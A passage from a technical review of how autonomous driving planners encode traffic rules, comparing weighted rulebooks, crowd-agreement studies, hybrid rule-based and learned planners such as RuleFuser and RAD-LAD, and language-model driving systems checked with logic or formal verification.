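In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give up strict priority between rules so that their planner can solve one optimisation problem per cycle instead of several, with a median time of 28 ms. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) with widely separated weights, which they describe as a priority bias. Even collision avoidance is a cost in the optimisation, so the planner can in principle trade it against other rules.

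In simulation on 150 recorded Waymo scenarios, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human driving. Its compliance with some individual rules was lower, including by 2.3 points on speed limits and 2.9 points on keeping off surfaces unsuitable for driving. The planner records in every cycle how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can at least find these trade-offs afterwards and ask whether anyone intended them.

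Weights can sometimes reproduce strict priority exactly. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) gives a geometric condition for this, but only for convex problems, in which any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Steering around an obstacle is not convex, because the average of a path to its left and a path to its right runs into it.

### Agreement with human judgement

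Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, examined whether people share the priorities that experts write down. They showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos of a car driving through the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data.

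The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs. On the rest, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched that preference 84.1% of the time, which is a fairer standard for the rulebook than 100%. Chang and colleagues later tested the rulebook from their ScenicRules benchmark on the same data.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Median annotator | 84.1% |
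| Random forest, trained on the data | 82.3% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the data | 79.1% |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a decision tree for incomparable pairs | 78.4% |

These differences are small, so a developer loses little accuracy by choosing a ranking that people can read. Many of the errors were on pairs the annotators disagreed about. But even where more than 90% of annotators agreed, Helou and colleagues' rulebook with the decision tree was wrong about 13% of the time.

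One such case exposes a weakness of strict priority. The car could either pass far too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Staying on the correct side was the higher rule, so the close pass ranked as the better option, but all 14 annotators preferred the video in which the car strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below some threshold. Weighted costs already behave somewhat like this, so their leakage can match what people want even though it seems a defect in theory.

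The trained models, a random forest and a logistic regression, made a worse mistake by rating hitting a pedestrian as preferable to hitting a vehicle. Of the 34 annotators, 29 judged the opposite. The rulebook's top rule prevents this error, which is a good reason to set the highest priorities by hand and use data for the lower ones.

The study covers sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Agreement with a crowd also isn't evidence that a behaviour is legal, since most drivers may find it reasonable to break a rule that a court would enforce.

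### Rankings that depend on the situation

A single ranking may not suit every situation. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark on combinations of traffic rules, uses one fixed order to decide the correct answers, and ranks road markings above "emergency exceptions". Read literally, that order keeps the car behind the van. Chang and colleagues give cases in which the order should change: an ambulance on duty may rank progress above keeping to its side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give distance a higher priority.

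One remedy is to write the exception into the rule. Manas and colleagues describe a framework in which the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception permits cautiously crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle. The monitor can then record such a crossing as justified.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, change the priorities of the rules to suit the situation. They trained a driving program with rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning) on simulated roads where an object blocks the lane. Near the object, the penalties for leaving the lane and leaving the road fall to a tenth of their normal size, while the penalty for collisions stays the same. The program completed more of the route with this change, but only when it planned whole trajectories rather than single control commands. It still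 failed sometimes, mostly by returning to its lane too early.

The exception is broader than its legal basis, which concerns only the solid line. Near an obstacle, it makes the penalty for leaving the road as low as the penalty for leaving the lane.

To measure the possible benefit, Chang and colleagues chose the best order of rule groups separately for each of Helou and colleagues' scenarios, always keeping safety first. This raised agreement with the crowd from 80.9% to about 86%. They appear to have scored each order on the same judgements they used to select it, so the gain on new scenarios is probably smaller.

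Some apparent exceptions may also result from a badly written rule. In one scenario, pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car should change lanes to restore clearance, but most annotators preferred it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues moved predictability above clearance for this scenario, but they also suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause. This distinction would correct the rule in every scenario without changing the ranking.

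When a vehicle selects its ranking by situation, part of the decision depends on the condition that triggers the switch. Bogdoll and colleagues' program received "the lane is blocked" as a fact from the simulator. On the road, a broken-down van can look much like one waiting in a queue, and a vehicle that mistakes a queuing van for a broken-down one will cross a solid line to overtake stationary traffic. The condition is therefore a design-time assumption of the kind Salem and colleagues want developers to write down. A useful record would state what counts as a blocked lane, which priorities change, what legal provision justifies the change and when the normal ranking resumes.

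### Testing planners against a ranking

ScenicRules evaluates driving software against ranked rules. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 objectives and sorted them into seven groups, from safety-critical rules to passenger comfort, so that users can reorder whole groups. They add 2<sup>*m*</sup> to a run's error value for each violated rule, where *m* is the number of lower-ranked rules, and scale the total so that 1 means the software broke every rule.

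The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, chosen to represent several thousand combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. In 30 runs per scenario, a search program varied details such as speeds to look for failures. Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

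| Scenarios | Rule-based: runs with a violation | Rule-based: mean error | Learned: runs with a violation | Learned: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

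The percentages give little information about safety, because they count violations of any of the 19 rules and the search is designed to find failures. The error values are more informative. The rule-based planner did slightly better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because following a given path leaves it few ways to avoid a collision. Both planners are simple, and Chang and colleagues leave more advanced software to future work.

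Two runs of one scenario show what the ranking adds. The car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. In one run it collides, breaking the rules on collisions, front clearance and time to collision. In the other it swerves and avoids the crash, but leaves the drivable area, its lane and the correct side of the road. Each run has three violations, so an unranked count can't distinguish them.

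## Combining a rule-based planner with a learned one

In the ScenicRules tests, the rule-based planner and the learned planner each did better in a different kind of scenario. Several teams have combined both kinds of planner in one vehicle, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses.

Developers usually train the learned planner by imitation, adjusting its parameters until its trajectories in recorded scenes lie close to those of the human drivers. This training measures only the distance from the recorded path. If a driver stopped half a metre before a stop line, a plan that stops one metre further on, over the line, gets the same penalty as a plan that stops one metre earlier. Patrikar and colleagues consider it impractical to teach the rules directly, because the driving logs would have to contain violations as well as compliance. Learned planners can also behave erratically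 in out-of-distribution scenes, meaning scenes unlike their training data.

A rule-based planner follows the rules wherever it drives, but its engineers have to model how other people will react. For example, the rule-based half of Patrikar and colleagues' RuleFuser assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity, so it can't predict that a driver will slow down to let it in. Human drivers also routinely depart from strict rules, and other road users expect them to.

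### A fallback layer behind the learned planner

One way to combine the two is to let the learned planner drive until it proposes something that a rule forbids. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested this arrangement at Level 5, then a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and passed each of its trajectories through three groups of checks:

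- whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, judged by limits on acceleration, jerk and curvature;
- whether it runs a red light or stop sign, violates the right of way or leaves the drivable surface;
- whether it overlaps with the predicted position of another road user or comes too close to one.

If a trajectory fails any check, the fallback layer generates simple alternatives that follow the lane, such as keeping a set speed or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the learned planner's proposal.

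In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92%, but the car also became more passive, with 29.5% more cases of falling well behind the recorded driver. Many of the interventions had simple causes, such as the learned planner cutting corners or treating a bus as if it were the size of a car.

Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. The layer could still miss a danger that none of its checks covered. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer did not limit how close the car could drive to a lane boundary, so the learned planner had left the fallback too little room.

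### How RuleFuser weighs rules against experience

A fallback layer applies the same checks equally strictly in every scene. Patrikar and colleagues wanted the rules to have more influence in scenes unlike those the learned planner was trained on. Their system, RuleFuser, therefore generates one set of three-second candidate trajectories, which the rule-based planner and the learned planner both assess.

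The rule-based planner ranks seven rules, from the most important down: avoid collisions, stay within the drivable area, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near the planned route and stay aligned with it. From this hierarchy it calculates a reward *R*<sub>*k*</sub> for each candidate *k*, as described above, and turns the rewards into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution:

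*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = exp(*R*<sub>*k*</sub>/*ζ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*R*<sub>*j*</sub>/*ζ*).

The constant *ζ*, called the temperature, determines how strongly the distribution favours the best candidate. If two rewards differ by 2, the better candidate is 7.4 times as probable at *ζ* = 1 but only 1.6 times as probable at *ζ* = 4.

The planner then multiplies these probabilities by *N*<sub>prior</sub>, a number the developers choose, to get the prior counts *β*<sub>prior</sub> = *N*<sub>prior</sub> · *p*. These counts act like earlier observations of *N*<sub>prior</sub> drivers in this scene who chose among the candidates in the proportions *p*.

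The learned planner also supplies counts, called evidence and written *n*. For each candidate, a neural network estimates how strongly the training data supports that choice in scenes like the current one. It uses a normalizing flow, a type of network that learns a probability density. Because a density must add up to 1, raising it around the training examples lowers it elsewhere, so unfamiliar scenes tend to receive little evidence. Developers therefore don't need examples of such scenes for training.

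RuleFuser adds the two sets of counts, *β*<sub>post</sub> = *β*<sub>prior</sub> + *n*, and divides each candidate's sum by the total for all candidates. The result is the posterior mean, which RuleFuser uses as the candidate's final probability. The following example has three candidates and an *N*<sub>prior</sub> of 100.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule probabilities *p* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
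| Prior counts | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Evidence in a familiar scene | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Posterior mean | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Evidence in an unfamiliar scene | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Posterior mean | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The learned planner prefers B in both scenes, but RuleFuser chooses B only in the familiar one. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the two planners' probabilities. The rule-based planner's weight is *N*<sub>prior</sub> / (*N*<sub>prior</sub> + *E*), where *E* is the total evidence. This weight is 9% in the familiar scene and 91% in the unfamiliar one.

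This calculation doesn't preserve the hierarchy's strict priority, because the top rule contributes only a number of counts, which enough evidence can outweigh. The car also follows a slightly different trajectory from the one checked against the rules. After RuleFuser chooses a candidate, it applies a small correction that the network learned from human driving, and it doesn't check the rules again.

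### Results from Boston and Singapore

Patrikar and colleagues tested RuleFuser on nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs with a matching simulator. They trained it on scenes from Boston and tested it on other Boston scenes and on scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They then repeated the experiment with the cities swapped. They tried 15 values of *N*<sub>prior</sub> and reported detailed results for the value with the best safety score on validation data from the training city.

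In the table, imitation error is the average distance between the plan and the path the human driver took. The safety score runs from 0 (best) to 100 and covers only collisions and leaving the road. It is roughly two thirds of the collision rate plus one third of the off-road rate.

| Trained in → tested in | Planner | Imitation error | Collisions | Off-road | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
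| Boston → Boston | Learned | 0.41 m | 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.55 |
| | Rule-based | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.70 m | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.51 |
| Boston → Singapore | Learned | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 |
| | Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 |
| Singapore → Singapore | Learned | 0.44 m | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.31 |
| | Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
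| | RuleFuser | 0.80 m | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| Singapore → Boston | Learned | 0.57 m | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| | Rule-based | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.85 m | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 |

RuleFuser had the best safety score in all four tests. When the test city was unfamiliar, it improved on the learned planner's score by 58.18% in Singapore and 18.67% in Boston. Patrikar and colleagues report the average of these, 38.43%.

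The larger of these two gains, in Singapore, is weak evidence for combining the planners, because the rule-based planner alone scored 0.25 there and switching off the learned planner would have brought an improvement of about 55%. The smaller gain in Boston is more persuasive, because neither planner did well there alone (0.75 and 0.76) and the combination scored 0.61. The two planners apparently fail in different scenes. The learned one leaves the road more often, while the rule-based one is limited by its assumption of constant velocity. That assumption matters more in Boston, where an average scene has about 11 vehicles near the car, compared with about 3 in Singapore.

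In Boston, the familiar city, RuleFuser imitated human driving less closely than the learned planner did. Its imitation error was 0.70 m, against 0.41 m for the learned planner, and it picked the candidate closest to the human's choice in 56% of cases instead of 75%. The rules therefore had considerable influence even where the evidence was supposed to outweigh them. Without retraining, developers can lower *N*<sub>prior</sub> to bring the plans closer to human driving or raise it to bring them closer to the rule-based planner. Over the range they tried, Patrikar and colleagues found that some mixtures were safer than either planner alone. RuleFuser also offered better combinations of safety and imitation than a mixture with the same weights in every scene, so estimating familiarity had some benefit.

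That estimate separates the two cities less sharply than the worked example separates its two scenes. Total evidence fell from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore, but only from 1.07 million to 0.85 million in the reverse test. If *N*<sub>prior</sub> were set in each test to give the rules half the weight at the higher total, they would get 75% at the lower total in the first test (Singapore) but only 56% in the reverse test (Boston). Patrikar and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar city still contains many familiar scenes, such as following a lane straight ahead. This is a good reason for the total not to fall to zero, but it also makes the city's name a crude label for what is unfamiliar.

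The safety advantage only partly carried over to forecasting. A version trained in Boston to predict trajectories without route information was tested in Singapore, where its top forecast left the road in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the rules alone and 0.90% for the learned predictor.

### Familiar scenes and unlawful driving

RuleFuser gives the rules less weight when a scene resembles the training data, on the assumption that the learned planner can be trusted there. But a scene's resemblance to the training data doesn't determine whether a rule applies. If most drivers in the training city roll slowly through a certain kind of stop sign, the logs will contain many examples of this, and the rule will have the least weight where the habit is most common. If candidate B in the familiar scene above were unlawful and the rules gave it zero probability, it would still get 900 of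 the 1,100 counts, or 82%.

Switching to the rule-based planner can also be a mistake. Low evidence suggests that the learned planner may be unreliable, but not that the rule-based planner is any better. In the test where Boston was the unfamiliar city, the rule-based planner collided slightly more often than the learned one.

One reason to let experience override the rules is that people sometimes prefer a car that breaks the higher-ranked rule, as in the study by Helou and colleagues. A learned planner can pick up such exceptions from human drivers without anyone writing them down. This argument works for rules about comfort or staying close to the centre of a lane. It is much weaker for a red light, yet the same *N*<sub>prior</sub> applies to all seven rules. Developers could instead remove every candidate that breaks a rule they consider absolute and let RuleFuser choose among the rest.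 A final fallback layer, like the one in SafetyNet, would also catch violations introduced by the learned correction.

The experiments don't settle the legal question, because only two of the seven rules enter the safety score, and the rules on traffic lights and speed limits aren't among them. The hierarchy has no rule for yielding to pedestrians, so the requirement in section 26 of the StVO would have no influence even in an unfamiliar scene. Developers could add one without retraining the network, which is an advantage when traffic law changes. They would still have to record why they chose the value of *N*<sub>prior</sub>, because it determines how far human habit may override the law.

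Patrikar and colleagues ran all these tests open-loop, comparing each plan with a recording in which the other road users could not react to it. In one example, the rule-based planner moves off slowly and the car behind "hits" it, although a real driver might have braked. Open-loop testing tends to favour imitation, because the human driver did not crash and a plan identical to the human's would hardly ever count as a collision. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out the plan and the planner has to deal with the resulting situation. Patrikar and colleagues left thorough closed-loop testing of RuleFuser to future work. Patrikar (2025) repeats the results in *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence* and again leaves this testing to future work.

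### Recent accuracy instead of familiarity

A scene's familiarity is only indirect evidence of how well a model is performing in it. A system can check its forecasts of other vehicles directly, by observing where each vehicle went half a second later. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) uses these checks to combine a learned predictor with one that assumes the other driver follows a hierarchy of four rules. The later RuleFuser reuses the rule-based predictor.

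The system gives the learned predictor a weight *b* and the rule-based one 1 − *b*, starting at 0.5 each. After each observation it calculates *α* = *L* · *b*/(1 − *b*), where *L* is the ratio of the learned predictor's accuracy score to the other's. The new weight is

*b*<sub>new</sub> = 0.9 · *α*<sup>0.1</sup> / (1 + *α*<sup>0.1</sup>) + 0.05.

Because the exponent is small, the weights shift only slightly when one predictor outperforms the other. If the learned predictor does four times as well (*L* = 4), its weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and stays at about 0.53 however long the advantage lasts. In the experiments, the rule-based predictor's average weight was 0.53 or 0.54 on all three datasets, so the system mostly sampled about equally from both.

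On the nuPlan data, with 20 forecasts for each vehicle over four seconds, the average error was 2.38 m for the learned predictor, 1.66 m for the rule-based one and 1.95 m for the combination. The best of the 20 forecasts had an error of 0.87 m for the learned predictor, 0.96 m for the rule-based one and 0.54 m for the combination. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having two different kinds of forecast. For example, when the rule-based predictor wrongly assumes that a car will turn right, the learned one may have allowed for a left turn.

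A planner can't check its own decisions in the same way, because there is no correct answer half a second later to compare them with. Patrikar and colleagues nevertheless suggest adding past performance and how critical the situation is to RuleFuser's measure of familiarity. Adding criticality would partly answer the objection about stop signs, if "critical" covered legal duties as well as danger.

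### Rules as a starting point for training

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) puts the rules into the learned model itself. Its system, SHIFT, predicts where a vehicle will go by choosing from a fixed set of trajectories. A language model helps to convert written rules, such as stopping rules, into logical ones. A program then uses these to mark which trajectories in the set would comply in each training scene. These labels are synthetic, which gets round the lack of rule violations in driving logs.

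Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to recognise the compliant trajectories, which gives a value *μ* for each weight in its output layer and an estimate of how uncertain that value is. In the second, it learns from real driving, with a penalty for moving away from the first result. For a single weight *θ* with variance *σ*², the penalty is

(*λ*/2) · (*θ* − *μ*)² / *σ*²,

where *λ* sets the strength of the rules. Moving a weight by 0.2 costs 2*λ* if the first stage left a variance of 0.01, but only 0.02*λ* if the variance is 1. The network therefore keeps most firmly to what the rules determined most precisely, and real driving can still override it.

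SHIFT made more accurate forecasts than earlier methods on nuScenes, another set of driving records, and its stated probabilities better matched what happened. The tests included smaller training sets and locations absent from the training data. These results concern forecasts, so they give no direct evidence that a car would drive more lawfully. SHIFT also stores the rules in its network's weights, so engineers have to retrain the network when a rule changes, whereas RuleFuser keeps the rules separate and readable.

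### A hybrid tested in closed loop

Rule-based planners have tended to do better than learned ones in closed-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark and its planning competition, where entries that used learned planners did relatively well in the open-loop part, but the best closed-loop planner was mostly rule-based. The output of learned planners had to be processed further before they could drive in closed loop.

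*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner, RAD, with a learned one, LAD. RAD extends PDM-Closed, the planner that won the nuPlan competition. PDM-Closed fixes its possible paths at the start of a drive and can't change lanes. RAD searches for new paths at every step, includes neighbouring lanes and adds typical manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving. LAD is built on a small language model and can produce a short text along with its plan. It takes 43 milliseconds to produce a plan alone and 102 milliseconds to produce one with up to ten tokens (short pieces of text).

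The hybrid adds LAD's plan, and variations of it, to the candidates from RAD. A rule-based scorer then chooses from the whole set. Unlike RuleFuser, the hybrid does not estimate how familiar a situation is, and its learned planner can only supply candidates.

| Planner | Ordinary driving (Val14) | Difficult scenes (Test14-Hard) | Added obstacles and traffic (InterPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
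| RAD | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
| LAD | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |
| RAD and LAD combined | 92.35 | 81.36 | 74 |

Higher scores are better. Almost all the improvement over PDM-Closed came from RAD, which gained 30 points on InterPlan, and adding LAD brought another 2. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes counted as difficult only required a lane change. Test14-Hard, for example, consists of scenes selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the further gain on InterPlan to LAD's understanding of complicated traffic. That may be right, but the hybrid also had more candidates to choose from, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

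PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a formula designed to match nuPlan's official metrics, and RAD builds on the same formula, so both partly optimise for the benchmark. The formula covers collisions, the drivable area, progress, speed, direction of travel and comfort, but has no term for right of way or traffic lights. A high nuPlan score therefore indicates safe and efficient driving in the simulator more than compliance with a traffic code.

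RAD would get past the broken-down van, because when it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving against the direction of traffic and for leaving the drivable area. This raised its score from 90.22 to 92.99 on a separate set of InterPlan scenes. Like the exception that Bogdoll and colleagues trained, the relaxation goes further than allowing the vehicle to cross a solid line, and the formula contains no reference to the law that would justify it.

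## Training and checking language-based driving models with explicit rules

In the hybrid by Ghosh and colleagues, a small language model proposed trajectories and a rule-based scorer chose among them. A vision-language-action model can do the whole task itself. It takes camera images and text, such as a navigation instruction, and outputs driving actions, often with reasoning in words. As with other end-to-end models, engineers cannot read or edit a traffic rule in its weights. But part of its input and output is language, and traffic law is also written in language.

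Engineers can apply a written rule to a language-based driving system at three points. They can reward lawful actions during training, they can put the rule into the model's input or use it to correct the model's reasoning, or they can check the proposed action against the rule before the vehicle carries it out.

### Rule feedback during training

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model with two billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate a simple driving program in the simulator CARLA. From a set of about 20,000 images, it learned to predict the program's throttle and steering and to write a short analysis of the scene. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward actions that pass three checks based on the UK Highway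 Code:

- Safe speed (rule 125): the vehicle must not exceed the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- Following distance (rule 126): the gap must be at least the normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road.
- Priority (rules H1 and H2): the vehicle must begin to slow down in certain situations, for example when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing.

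For each image, the training program samples four actions close to the model's own prediction and calculates where each would take the vehicle a moment later. A separate vision-language model, which the training leaves unchanged, labels the scene with facts such as "wet road". A logic program uses these facts to determine which rules apply. Each applicable rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not. The reward is

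*R* = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared distance from the demonstrated action.

Suppose that two rules apply. An action that satisfies both but differs from the demonstration by 0.4 in throttle and 0.1 in steering receives a reward of 1 + 0.05 − 0.17 = 0.88. An action that copies the demonstration exactly but breaks one of the rules receives 0.025, so training makes the first action more likely. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a large enough deviation can outweigh a rule. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so a difference of 1.1 is possible. It would reduce the reward by 1.21, which is more than satisfying the second rule adds.

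Dagda and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning methods on about 3,600 images held out from training. The table shows results for the best method. Each rule's score runs from −1 (broken whenever it applied) to 1 (always satisfied).

| | After imitation | After rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 19.2% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 5.4% |
| Rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
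| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |

After training by imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of the checks but never slowed down when the priority rule applied. An overall compliance rate can therefore hide a complete failure on the rule that protects pedestrians.

The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the rules. The reward also penalises deviation from the demonstrations, so the second stage gave a weak model 15 more rounds of practice at imitation. Dagda and colleagues did not train a version with that penalty alone, which would have separated the two effects. They did remove one rule at a time:

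| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The last column supports this, but the priority column does not, because removing either of the other rules lowered the priority result almost as much as removing the priority rule itself. If these are percentages of the frames in which the rule applied, the model also learned to yield in about 94% of them without any feedback on yielding. This is probably because all three rules reward slower driving and the priority check requires only that the vehicle start to slow down. A car that brakes often can therefore pass the check without recognising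 the pedestrian, and the best version braked in 38.7% of cases when steering straight, compared with about 30% for the other two methods.

The evaluation also uses the same scene labels as the reward. If the labelling model overlooks a pedestrian, the training does not penalise any violation involving that pedestrian, and the test does not count it. One result suggests that the labels contain errors. Compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100% on roads labelled as icy, but Dagda and colleagues describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather, so some of those roads may have been wet rather than icy.

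All of this testing was offline. The model predicted the next five time steps for recorded scenes but never drove, so the results do not show whether it would stop in time at a crossing or how its errors would accumulate. In the vehicle, the trained model runs without the rule program, and nothing intervenes if it breaks a rule.

### Rules in the prompt

A language model can also read the traffic code directly. In an early example, *Driving with Regulation* (2024) by Cai and colleagues, a program retrieves the regulations relevant to a scene and a language model reasons about which actions comply. Engineers can look up which passage the program retrieved, and when the law changes, they can replace the text of the regulations instead of retraining the model.

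The drawback is that the model interprets the law again for every decision. In the method by Salem and colleagues, lawyers can examine the interpretation of "foreseeably" before anyone builds the vehicle. With retrieval, the model may interpret the word differently in two similar scenes, misread an exception, or apply a passage that does not fit.

Merely adding rules to the prompt seems to have a small effect. Lin, Illing and Althoff (*SanDRA*, 2025) described three German traffic rules in the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tested it on 800 recorded urban scenarios. With the rules, the model's first proposal was safe slightly more often, but its agreement with the human drivers did not noticeably change. A newer model might make better use of the rules, but its interpretation of the law would still need checking.

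### Correcting the model's reasoning with logic

In *SafeAuto*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the rules between the model's reasoning and its control values. Their model first describes an action in words, such as slowing to a stop, then gives a reason, and finally predicts a speed and course. They translated rules from the California Driver Handbook into first-order logic, which joins statements about objects or scenes using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". One formula reads roughly "if there is a stop sign, stop or decelerate, and do not pull over".

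These formulas form a Markov logic network, which gives each formula a weight. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*W*), where *W* is the total weight of the formulas that the action satisfies. Suppose the model proposes to accelerate at a red light. One formula, with an illustrative weight of 1.5, favours whatever the model proposes, and another, with a weight of 3, forbids accelerating at a red light. Accelerating satisfies only the first and stopping only the second, so the probability of stopping is

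e<sup>3</sup> / (e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>1.5</sup>) ≈ 0.82.

The system then overrides the proposal and prompts the model again with the corrected action. If the weights were reversed, the proposal would stand. Zhang and colleagues learn the weights partly from recorded driving and partly from simulated combinations of facts, which can include dangerous situations missing from the recordings. A rule that the recorded drivers often broke may still get a low weight, much as common habits can outweigh a rule in RuleFuser.

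The formulas also show how a translation can go wrong. The stop-sign formula accepts deceleration in place of a stop. That is reasonable during the approach, but the formula does not represent time, so it never requires the car to come to rest. For one dataset, the formula with the highest weight rules out accelerating, passing on the left and yielding at a solid red light. By itself, it would let a car drive through the light at constant speed, and the ban on yielding has no obvious legal basis. Other formulas among the 35 for that dataset may forbid driving through the light. Engineers can at least find and correct such mistakes, because the formulas are explicit.

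While the system runs, object detectors and GPT-4o perform a second translation, turning the scene and the driving model's sentence into the facts and actions that the formulas use. If a detector misses a stop sign, the stop-sign rule has no effect. Zhang and colleagues say this extraction step could be improved.

On DriveLM, a set of recorded scenes with questions about driving, SafeAuto chose the correct behaviour in 74.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for the best earlier system. Much of the gain came from a separate component that retrieves similar past drives for the model to consult, but retrieval brought almost no improvement without the facts extracted for the rules. The logic network also corrected some unsafe actions, although the underlying model was already cautious.

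SafeAuto checks the action the model states in words, but not the numbers it then predicts. Even after SafeAuto corrects the action to "stop", the model could still predict a speed at which the car does not stop.

### Verifying proposed actions with SanDRA

Lin and colleagues check whether the vehicle can physically and lawfully carry out what a language model proposes. The model receives a written description of the scene and returns three ranked proposals. Each combines a longitudinal action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lateral one (follow the lane, or change to the left or right lane).

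The framework translates each proposal into temporal logic. "Decelerate" becomes G(*a* < −0.2), so the acceleration must stay below −0.2 m/s² throughout the next few seconds. "Change to the left lane" becomes FG(*in left lane*), so the vehicle must eventually reach that lane and stay there. The framework combines this formula with formal traffic rules and uses reachability analysis to calculate which states the vehicle could still reach. If no states remain at some time step, it rejects the proposal and tries the next. If all three proposals fail, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory prepared in parallel.

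In one German urban scenario, the car was approaching an intersection at 7.7 m/s when the user told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first, changing to the right lane at constant speed second, and decelerating in the current lane third. The check rejected the first proposal because every position the car could reach at 2.4 seconds overlapped with the vehicle ahead, and the second because it would also end in a collision. The third was safe, but it failed once the traffic rules were added. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking unless there is a good reason for it. The fail-safe trajectory brought the car to a standstill.

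Lin and colleagues then let the system drive on a simulated motorway. The table gives the results for their setting with dense traffic on four lanes, where DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, did worst. Each run lasted up to 30 steps, and every version of SanDRA had the traffic rules in its prompt.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance | Distance travelled | Steps under fail-safe control |
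|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, most likely predictions, rules not checked | 73.3% | 17.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely predictions, rules checked | 96.7% | 27.2 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions, rules not checked | 100% | 21.4 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions, rules checked | 100% | 27.7 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

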